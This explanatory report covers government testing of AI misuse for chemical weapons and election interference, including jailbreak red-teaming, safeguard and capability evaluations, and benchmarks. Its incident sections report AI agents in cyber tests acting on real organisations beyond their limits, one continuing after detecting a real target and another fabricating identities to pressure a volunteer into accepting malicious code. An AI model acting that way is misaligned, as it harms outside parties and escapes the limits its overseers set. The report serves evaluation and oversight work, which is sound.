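# Government tests of AI misuse for chemical weapons and election interference

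## What is a government doing when it replicates an attack that uses AI?

AI misuse testing means acting out, under controlled conditions, what a malicious person would do with an AI system, and recording how much help that person would get. Governments run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A tester may ask for help with a chemical weapon, or for material to mislead voters before an election, but nobody builds the weapon or sends out the material. The resulting measurement can affect what protections the developer adds and whether it releases the model at all.

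Most of these exercises are red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary. Armies and computer-security firms did this long before chatbots existed. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test a model before its public release.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

A government misuse test imitates someone who uses an AI system as a tool to harm others. This differs from an attack on the AI system itself, in which an intruder might steal the data it holds or flood it with requests until it stops working for everyone else. The two can overlap, because a person who wants harmful help may first have to get past the model's protections, which is a small attack on the system.

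The attack that a tester reproduces has five steps. A person forms a goal, makes a request, gets it past the model's safeguards, receives an answer, and acts on that answer in the world. The safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Harm follows only if every step succeeds. The attack cannot be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, so a finding about one step, however striking, is not enough to show that the whole attack would work.

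Testers describe the person at the start of the chain in a threat model, an explicit account of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they have and lack. For example, a museum shop might write one for a visitor who wants to steal a postcard and has a deep coat pocket and ten minutes, but no key to the display case. Since this visitor can't unlock the case, the shop would watch the open racks rather than change the lock.

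The choice of attacker matters because an answer that is useless to a trained chemist may greatly help a beginner. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared how twelve AI developers describe potential attackers in their published safety policies. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon's policy describes "a non-subject matter expert". Anthropic's describes people with something like an undergraduate science degree and, for novel weapons, expert-backed teams with money. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Zhang proposes that testers specify six things about the attacker in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details settle practical questions such as whether a model should get five tries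 at a task or a hundred, which depends on how patient and well funded the imagined attacker is.

Many requests are harder to judge than openly criminal ones because they are dual-use, meaning the help could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Scale AI, a US company, has built a chemistry test with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI's Madhu Sehwag gives the harmless example of the process for making a protein, which can yield a good material or a bad one. A model that answers every such question will sometimes help someone who intends harm, but refusing them all would fail students and working chemists.

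A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Suppose a publisher sets up a chatbot to discuss a detective novel without revealing the murderer. A prompt that gets it to name the murderer is a jailbreak, even though the answer does no serious harm.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the testers do | Links it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
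| Capability evaluation | Set the model tasks, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed | The answer | Whether an attacker could obtain the answer, or use it |
| Safeguard evaluation | Try to obtain blocked help and record the effort it takes | The request and the safeguards | Whether the attacker could carry out what the answer describes |
| Uplift study | Give people the same task, some with a model and some without | The person, the answer and its use in a substitute task | Whether safeguards would have stopped them, and whether the task resembles the real one |
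| End-to-end simulation | Play the attack through in an artificial setting | All five, in imitation | How closely the imitation resembles the world |

In a capability evaluation, evaluators test a model without its safeguards because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Developers frequently supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The cheapest capability evaluation is a set of questions that software puts to the model and marks. Evaluators can then compare the model's score with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test.

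The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its work on cyber-attacks that question banks often miss the upper limit of a model's ability, and so understate what a sophisticated attacker could get from it. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* addresses this with "expert probing", in which cyber and AI specialists work on a model together. They look for the most it can do and the least human input it needs to finish a task.

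A safeguard evaluation tests a model with its protections on. In a simple version, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and other parts of the UK government wrote questions seeking technical help with crime, some explicitly harmful and some dual-use, and reworded them to create more. AISI put the questions to a range of models, and a language model sorted the replies into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial ones. AISI acknowledges that the tests used only text, allowed only one exchange and measured only compliance. A real attacker can try again after a refusal, so AISI also has a red team that does the same. The New York Times reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

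Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. The comparison matters because FedScoop's looser definition, help beyond what a person already knows, would also count anything learned from a library book. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices several frontier models and limited a similar group to ordinary internet search. The group with models was about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge questions, but answering such questions is several steps short of laboratory work. AISI plans studies of the same design for cyber-attacks and other crime.

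End-to-end simulation is most advanced in computer security, where a copy of a network behaves much like the original and a break-in hurts nobody. AISI has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which The New York Times says would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Tests involving chemical weapons or elections cannot be as complete. Testers cannot make and release a weapon to see whether the instructions were right, so at some point they have to substitute a harmless task or an expert's judgement. A democratic government cannot manipulate its own voters as an experiment, but it can recruit volunteers for a study or rehearse its officials' response.

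David Krueger, a professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted by Zhang). He is plainly right about safeguards. A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a gap, but a week of failed attempts proves little, because a better or more patient team might have succeeded. His claim that tests can show danger is probably too strong for capability tests. A high score establishes that the model can supply one part of what an attack requires, but the danger also depends on who is asking and what they could do with the answer.

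### Why chemical weapons and elections share a list

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its work into six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Chemical weapons belong under dual-use science. Election interference fits under human influence, which covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive. AISI picks risks that governments have a role in addressing and that could do severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. A chemical attack and a corrupted election can both meet these criteria. Both attackers may also use the same general-purpose model, through the same chat window, and face the same safeguards.

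Not every government mandate pairs chemical weapons with election interference. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the US centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate does not include elections, and its closest item is "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems, which is a different risk from an American model writing false election leaflets for anyone who asks.

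Chemical weapons and election interference differ in nearly every respect that matters to a tester. Making a chemical weapon takes rare skill and materials that are hard to get, and a single use can kill immediately. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to make the same conduct a crime at home. The treaty defines these weapons partly by purpose, so a factory may lawfully hold a toxic chemical that would be illegal in an arsenal, but no private person has a legitimate need for a working weapon.

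Election interference mostly uses speech, much of it lawful. A volunteer with no rare skills and no computer could write a misleading leaflet. With AI, one person can cheaply produce thousands of versions, each tailored to its reader. The harm is hard to trace because a voter who changes their mind has usually heard from many sources, and a close result has many causes.

A chemistry test therefore measures whether a model's answers are accurate and complete, which specialists can judge. Even one good answer to the wrong person may be dangerous. For elections, there is little doubt that a model can write a leaflet, so the useful measurements are how much it will produce, at what cost, and whether readers believe it. There is also more public evidence about elections than about chemistry. The AI Security Institute leaves the details of its dual-use science work out of its published agenda,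 but it has published a study, mentioned by The New York Times, which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

### Who runs the tests

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its current name on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. No statute establishes AISI. It is part of a government department, and ministers moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). It does its own testing, though in 2024 the UK also paid a contractor to reproduce attacks that use AI. The New York Times put its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. That is presumably a total over several years, since Mint's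 *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column, gives an annual budget of about £66 million. AISI is due to receive a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. Anthropic declined to submit its latest one in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Access can also depend on the US government. The Trump administration for a time barred testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, and AISI had resumed its tests by 12 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The plans that ministers announced that day would not change AISI's legal powers. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in ITPro's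 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers.

CAISSI, the American counterpart, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but left its role much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches a presidential order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. By May 2026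 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, all under voluntary agreements with developers.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and a loan brings the year's total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which would leave the US centre with about thirty people. A bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed CAISI. It also doesn't control what it publishes. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop issuing its model assessments,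 according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an auditor that works for Congress, which created it in 1921. It is far larger than either testing body, with more than 3,000 staff and a budget of around $800 million in recent years, but it spends nearly all of that money on other subjects. Its legal right to see records applies mainly to federal agencies and gives it no general right to access a company's unreleased model. It can still test chatbots that are open to the public, and its auditors have covertly tested four.

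The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024 with a staff of over a hundred, is the only one of these bodies whose requests have legal force. It oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from a developer and access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission's power to fine providers of the models with the most serious risks took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The Act covers models on the EU market and models whose output people use in the EU. CMS finds it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that its developer blocks in Europe but someone elsewhere uses to attack European computers.

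## What did the UK pay a contractor to reproduce in 2024?

In September 2024 AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, hired the American company Pattern Labs to find new ways of getting harmful help out of frontier models and to devise protections against them. The contract, "AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards", was worth £459,875. Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's public register of contracts, lists a start date of 17 September and a six-month term, which AISI could extend by three months. Getting past a model's safeguards is only one of the steps an attacker must take to cause harm, and the published description of the work does not include rehearsing a chemical attack or a rigged election.

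### What Pattern Labs was to deliver

Under the notice, a supplier "may produce" reports and advice on new attacks, code for attacks and matching protections, experiments to evaluate both, and datasets of tasks that a model should refuse. With the code, AISI could take an attack that worked on one model, run it against another model, or against the same model after its developer had changed the protections, and count how often it still worked. The datasets make those counts comparable because every model gets the same requests.

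Pattern Labs also had to provide a research team that met an AISI researcher once a week. PublicTechnology, a British news site that covers government technology, quoted further passages of the contract. In the first month, the company would agree the scope with AISI's safeguards researchers and write a plan for discovering attacks. After that, it would deliver advice, code and data continuously. The models would include Meta's Llama 2 and the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The attacks had to resemble those likely in the real world, and would include attacks through the text a model receives and through the data used to train it.

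### Where chemical weapons and elections come in

The contract text in PublicTechnology's report lists examples of crimes an attacker might want help with: developing chemical or biological weapons, cybercrime, theft, fraud and election interference. The public notice doesn't mention chemical weapons or elections. Its examples of tasks a model should refuse are hate speech, malicious code, media that incites violence, and illegal imagery.

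Both lists only give examples, so neither determines what Pattern Labs had to test. Under the published wording, the company could have fulfilled the contract without writing any questions about toxic chemicals or elections. The plan from the first month would have determined which harms the company tested for.

The contract covered jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with a harmful task, such as a cyberattack or fraud. It left out ordinary attacks that interrupt a service or steal users' data, so PublicTechnology's description of the work as replicating "cyberattacks" is misleading.

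The published terms did not call for specialists to check a model's chemistry, an uplift study, or any test of whether AI-written material changes votes. A successful experiment under this contract could therefore show that a safeguard had failed without showing that the help the model then gave was useful.

### AISI's other purchases

AISI bought some of the missing parts elsewhere. Find a Tender (2024), the government's register for larger contracts, lists a purchase of biology tests from FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation. Contracts Finder lists the other purchases.

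| Supplier | Work | Dates | Value | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations in which the model can use tools | Awarded 18 January 2024 | £235,084 | Find a Tender |
| Gray Swan | Robust safeguards and measurement of offensive cyber capability | 29 January to 25 March 2024 | £128,770 | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice | 1 February to 25 April 2024 | £293,151, raised from £195,434 | Contracts Finder |
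| Pattern Labs | "AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards" | 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025, including the optional months | £459,875 | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs | "Accessible Cyber Attacks" | Same dates | £459,000 | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | Threat models, and classifications of attacks and safeguards | 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630 | Contracts Finder |

Pattern Labs' second September contract, "Accessible Cyber Attacks", was for capability evaluations. AISI wanted sets of questions to test for abilities that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people can do without AI. Together, the two contracts would cover what a model can do for an attacker and how an attacker might get it to comply.

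The order of the purchases is a little odd, because Faculty, a London company, began improving AISI's threat models in November, after Pattern Labs' month of scoping should have ended. AISI already had threat models, but Pattern Labs presumably chose its first attacks without the improved versions.

Pattern Labs' three contracts came to about £1.2 million, nearly two-thirds of the total value of the six contracts. AISI awarded the first of the three directly, and it also bought the Gray Swan and FutureHouse work without competition. It said no other supplier was technically able to do the FutureHouse work. None of the six notices mentions chemistry, although AISI had reported its own chemical and biological tests of leading models by May 2024.

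### The closest published work

Neither AISI nor the company, now called Irregular, has published any report, code or dataset that it identifies as an output of "AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards". The contract does not appear by name in AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, or in Irregular's list of publications, which runs to December 2025. Some of the work may have been used in later AISI tests without credit. Keeping the work private is reasonable because a collection of working attacks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to refuse the exact questions in a public dataset.

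The nearest public equivalent to the datasets is AgentHarm, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) that Gray Swan, not Pattern Labs, developed with AISI. It appeared on 14 October 2024, less than a month after the Pattern Labs contract began. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tests agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as web search to carry out a task in several steps. Earlier jailbreak research had mostly looked at chatbots that only answer questions.

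AgentHarm contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment, drugs, copyright and disinformation. Disinformation is the closest to election interference. According to Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, each harmful task has a harmless counterpart so that a model cannot look safe by refusing everything.

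An agent scores highly only if it accepts the harmful request and then completes the steps competently. Counting refusals alone would overstate the danger, because some jailbreaks make a model agree to help but then produce nonsense. The tools in AgentHarm are simulated, so an agent that uses the email tool doesn't send a real email. Andriushchenko and colleagues also withheld 30 per cent of the tasks from publication, which lets testers check whether a model has just learned the public ones.

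Gray Swan's *AgentHarm* (2024) reported that agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models, showed limited resistance to even basic jailbreaks. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are evidence about the safeguards of 2024, not those of 2026. AISI's red team has since put more weight on how much effort a jailbreak takes.

### The contractor's later trouble

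Pattern Labs renamed itself Irregular. In September 2025, Irregular (2025) said it had raised $80 million and was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. It also said that the UK government used its system for scoring the difficulty of cyber challenges. Irregular and AISI later published joint research on how much computing a fair cyber test needs.

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests run by Irregular. The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but a connection was open. In one scenario, an invented company also shared its name with a real website. Models that reached real systems treated them as part of the exercise and attacked them.

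Anthropic was the first of the four to disclose this, on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and it blamed the error on a misunderstanding with Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case, separate from the July incident in which its models escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Meta disclosed a case within days and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026).

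Google did not confirm until September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, although Irregular had told the developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Google said it saw no need for a public statement because the companies had suffered no damage. It had made sure they were notified, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's reporting.

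Irregular's August 2026 account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, treats all the disclosures as one issue arising from "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. All three may well have shared the open connection, but the clash of names, which Irregular discusses at most length, explains only one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that several incidents can share a cause and still be separate. He also complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post.

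Constantin is mostly right to read the affair as a failure of supplier management rather than four developers losing control of four models, since no model had to break out of anything. But this reading understates the models' role. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 detected that it had reached a real company and continued. A newer Anthropic model stopped when it detected the same thing, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

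### What this means for outsourcing dangerous tests

Hiring a specialist gives a government or a developer skills it lacks, but it also divides responsibility for keeping the test contained. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular built the environment, and neither noticed that the two did not match. Either could have found the mismatch by checking the connections before the first run. Anthropic has since said it will approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and that vendors' systems need the same protection and monitoring as a developer's own. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and what should stop a test.

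Irregular says it has fixed the fault, will check invented names before each run and is expanding human review of what models do. It also defends giving models some controlled access to the internet. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. The incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the log of a simulated attack is full of suspicious activity even when the test is going to plan. But spotting such incidents is a large part of what customers pay a testing company for. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the problem before it sold the service.

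The known incidents date from April 2026 onwards, after the UK's 2024 contract had ended, and there is no evidence that they affected it. They also happened in tests where the model could act on a network, and a chatbot that only answers chemistry questions cannot break into a company that way. The greater risk in outsourcing chatbot tests is probably a leak, because the contractor may end up holding both working jailbreaks and the answers they produced. The public summary of the 2024 contract includes no terms on securing the test environment or storing the results, though the full contract may well have them.

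### AISI's own incident

Doing the work in-house would not have removed the risk. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's own cyber tests, in which Irregular was not involved. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, or otherwise beyond the test's limits. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

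One run in twelve is far higher than Irregular's rate, but the test conditions were different. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days before the discovery. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved.

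AISI disclosed much more than Irregular did, including counts, dates and model names. It said it would work with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also checking that each task can be solved by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. An update on 1 October described security changes already made and work remaining.

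## How do governments measure whether a model could help make a chemical weapon?

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which describes an exercise they ran for a conference of the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The organisers wanted to know how someone could misuse new drug-discovery methods. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, ran the exercise with its software, which proposes molecules and predicts their effects on the body. The company normally discards molecules that the software predicts to be toxic, but for the exercise it looked for them, and in less than six hours it had a list of about 40,000. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

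The team did not make any of these molecules or work out how to make them. It also did not measure their toxicity, so the list contains only predictions, some of which are probably wrong. The exercise showed that software for designing medicines can propose poisons as quickly as it proposes medicines, which the team admitted it had never considered. It did not show that anyone was closer to having a weapon. The harder problems for an attacker are obtaining what is needed to make a substance, making it and surviving the attempt.

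Specialists ran the 2022 exercise using their own software. Government testers have since concentrated on language models, which people without training can question in ordinary words. They test how well a model can explain, plan and correct laboratory work. The tests they have described publicly use stand-in tasks from ordinary or dual-use science.

### AISI's question sets

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a private set of more than 280 chemistry questions and a similar set for biology. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. They are open-ended, so the model has to write its own answer. AISI puts each question to a model ten times, and other language models mark the answers. As a baseline, experts with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored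 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

AISI usually gives a model's score relative to the experts. Suppose museum guides average 40% on a hard pottery quiz and a model scores 60%. The model is 20 points ahead. Dividing those 20 points by the guides' 40 gives 0.5, so the model is 50% above the experts:

relative score = (model's score − expert baseline) ÷ expert baseline

If the guides had averaged 50%, the same model would be only 20% above them.

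The headline finding in AISI's summary is that models exceed experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions. AISI's figure gives that value for biology, with chemistry behind but "quickly catching up". The 60% is a relative difference, not a gap of 60 percentage points. On the same scale, the models of 2022 were 0.4 below the biology experts, who scored 38%, and a gap of 40 points would put those models below zero. The best biology score must therefore have been about 1.6 times 38%, or 61%, which means that model still got nearly four questions in ten wrong.

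By AISI's figures, a score of 61% in chemistry would be only 27% above the experts' score, because the chemists did better on their questions than the biologists did on theirs. A higher expert baseline also lowers the maximum possible relative score.

| AISI test | Expert baseline | Relative score if a model got everything right |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | +163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | +108% |
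| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | +127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | +163% |

A smaller lead over the experts in chemistry therefore doesn't mean that models know less chemistry than biology.

AISI estimates the uncertainty in a score by dividing the spread of results across questions by the square root of the number of questions. With 280 questions, this standard error is at most about three percentage points. That is small compared with a 20-point lead over the experts, but large enough to make the ranking of two models with similar scores unreliable.

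### Which experts?

The choice of experts to compare a model with can matter more than the statistical error. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, eight chemists averaged 73.3% on the same 600 questions, but one scored 94.1% on questions from his own field. The most common answer among the eight was correct 99.7% of the time. A model that beats the average chemist may therefore still score well below a specialist, and further below a group of chemists who pool their answers.

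This hardly matters if the threat model is a lone beginner, who would already gain a lot from help at the level of an average chemist. It matters much more for the expert-backed teams that Anthropic's policy also describes, because they may already know more than the people who set the baseline, and a model that beats the baseline may not help them.

An overall average can also hide a weakness in the relevant topic. ChemBench, a public test of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, used 19 specialists as its human baseline. Even the weakest of the 31 models in the original comparison scored almost 50% higher than the average chemist, according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*. Yet the models did poorly on chemical safety and analytical chemistry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still describes the best models as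 ahead of human experts on average but struggling with some basic tasks.

### Long written tasks

Answering a question about a technique is easier than planning a whole experiment. *ChemArgus* (2026) points out that most chemistry benchmarks mark only the final answer, so they detect a mistake without showing where it occurred. For its long-form tasks, AISI has the model write a protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Language models then mark the protocol from 1 to 10 against a rubric that lists what it must contain.

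A score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. Under a similar rubric, a detailed cake recipe that left out flour would fail. The cut-off prevents a long, fluent answer from scoring well when it omits an essential component.

AISI checked the rubric by testing selected protocols in a real laboratory, and it first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. This is stronger evidence than a quiz score because the laboratory work tested whether the instructions worked. AISI also mentions protocols for chemistry experiments, so the method is not limited to biology, but the detailed public results mostly are. The three tasks whose results AISI plots over time are all in dual-use biology.

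AI safety tests often group biology and chemistry together. *It's time we took Chem out of Chem-Bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for separating them. It acknowledges that a pathogen can spread by itself, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone produces and releases. The two fields also need different materials, equipment and skills, so a model's ability to write a good biology protocol is weak evidence that it could write a good chemistry protocol.

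### Laboratory troubleshooting

A beginner's first attempt at an experiment often fails, and somebody has to work out why before the next one can go better. To test whether a model can do this, AISI uses a subset of its open-ended questions, each about a common problem in experimental work. Experts scored 38% on the chemistry questions and 44% on the biology ones. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model AISI tested did.

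The most striking figure in the section on chemistry and biology is again for biology, where the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. AISI gives the experts' baseline score in biology as 44%, so the best models scored about 84%.

Another group of tests adds photographs of, for example, glassware or an instrument reading. The questions imitate how a novice would ask for help, since someone who doesn't know what caused a problem can still send a picture of it. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks that AISI does not identify, and models first outscored them in mid-2025. Uplift studies test whether such advice gets a beginner through real laboratory work.

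### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first test to come from a February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as designing molecules, procedures for making them and managing information. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

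Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. A typical model was right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Models still answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

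A model that recognises a dual-use question and answers it may be doing the right thing, because most people who ask mean no harm. The lack of any relationship between risk and refusal is more worrying, since it suggests that the models refuse the wrong questions. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a company building an automated chemistry laboratory, supports this, finding that many models either refused a lot of harmless chemistry or answered questions about controlled substances. The results varied with the model and how the question was asked.

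The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Scale gave FedScoop no expert baseline, so 67% could be far above a working chemist's score or below it. Scale's Madhu Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but a test given only to models cannot measure that. All the published results come from Scale, which sells testing to governments. FedScoop quotes two Scale employees and nobody from CAISSI. CAISSI's involvement in the research makes a poor test less likely, but it is not an independent check of the results.

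MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from drug research, tests legitimate work that overlaps with what a chemical attacker would need to know. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, against 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra models got about 95% of the credit for molecular structures but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties, according to *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

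*ChemInsight* (2026), by contrast, reports consistently low scores, even for the latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Its 203 questions are divided into 50 groups, and the questions in each group get progressively harder. One of its two scores measures how far into a group the model gets, which is demanding because small error rates accumulate. A model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get five in a row right only about a third of the time.

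### WMDP-Chem and the limits of multiple choice

Scale AI also helped create an older public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. The team left out the most sensitive material so that it could publish the test, which makes the questions a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A model that does badly on them probably lacks that knowledge too, but a high score doesn't show whether a model has it.

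Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive and need no judge, since software can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. But they inflate scores, because a model that picks at random from four options will get about 25% right. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 78% then corresponds to a *k* of about 71%, and a score of 59% to about 45%. Models can also rule out implausible options, so the true share may be even lower.

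Those two scores are close to the ends of a recent range. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model whose weights anyone can download, lists WMDP-Chem scores from 58.6% to 78.2% for the models it compares. GPT-4 scored about 65% in the original 2024 paper, so the best model on Reflection's list was only about 13 points ahead of GPT-4, and the weakest was behind it. This comparison probably understates how much models have improved, because Reflection's selection may not include the strongest models and refusals may have lowered some scores.

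Progress on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by experts, was much faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, compared with an expert baseline of 70%. Once most models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests had reached this point. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. The recent gains were mostly on the harder tasks, which are also the ones with a theoretical link to real-world risk.

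A test's answer format alone can hide an improvement between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a virology test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. The test's creators later used a version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

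### What makes a score too low

A test shows the least a model can do, and an attacker may get more out of it. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. AISI measured the effect of elicitation in cyber tests by spending two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points without any change to the model. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the text processing the original needed.

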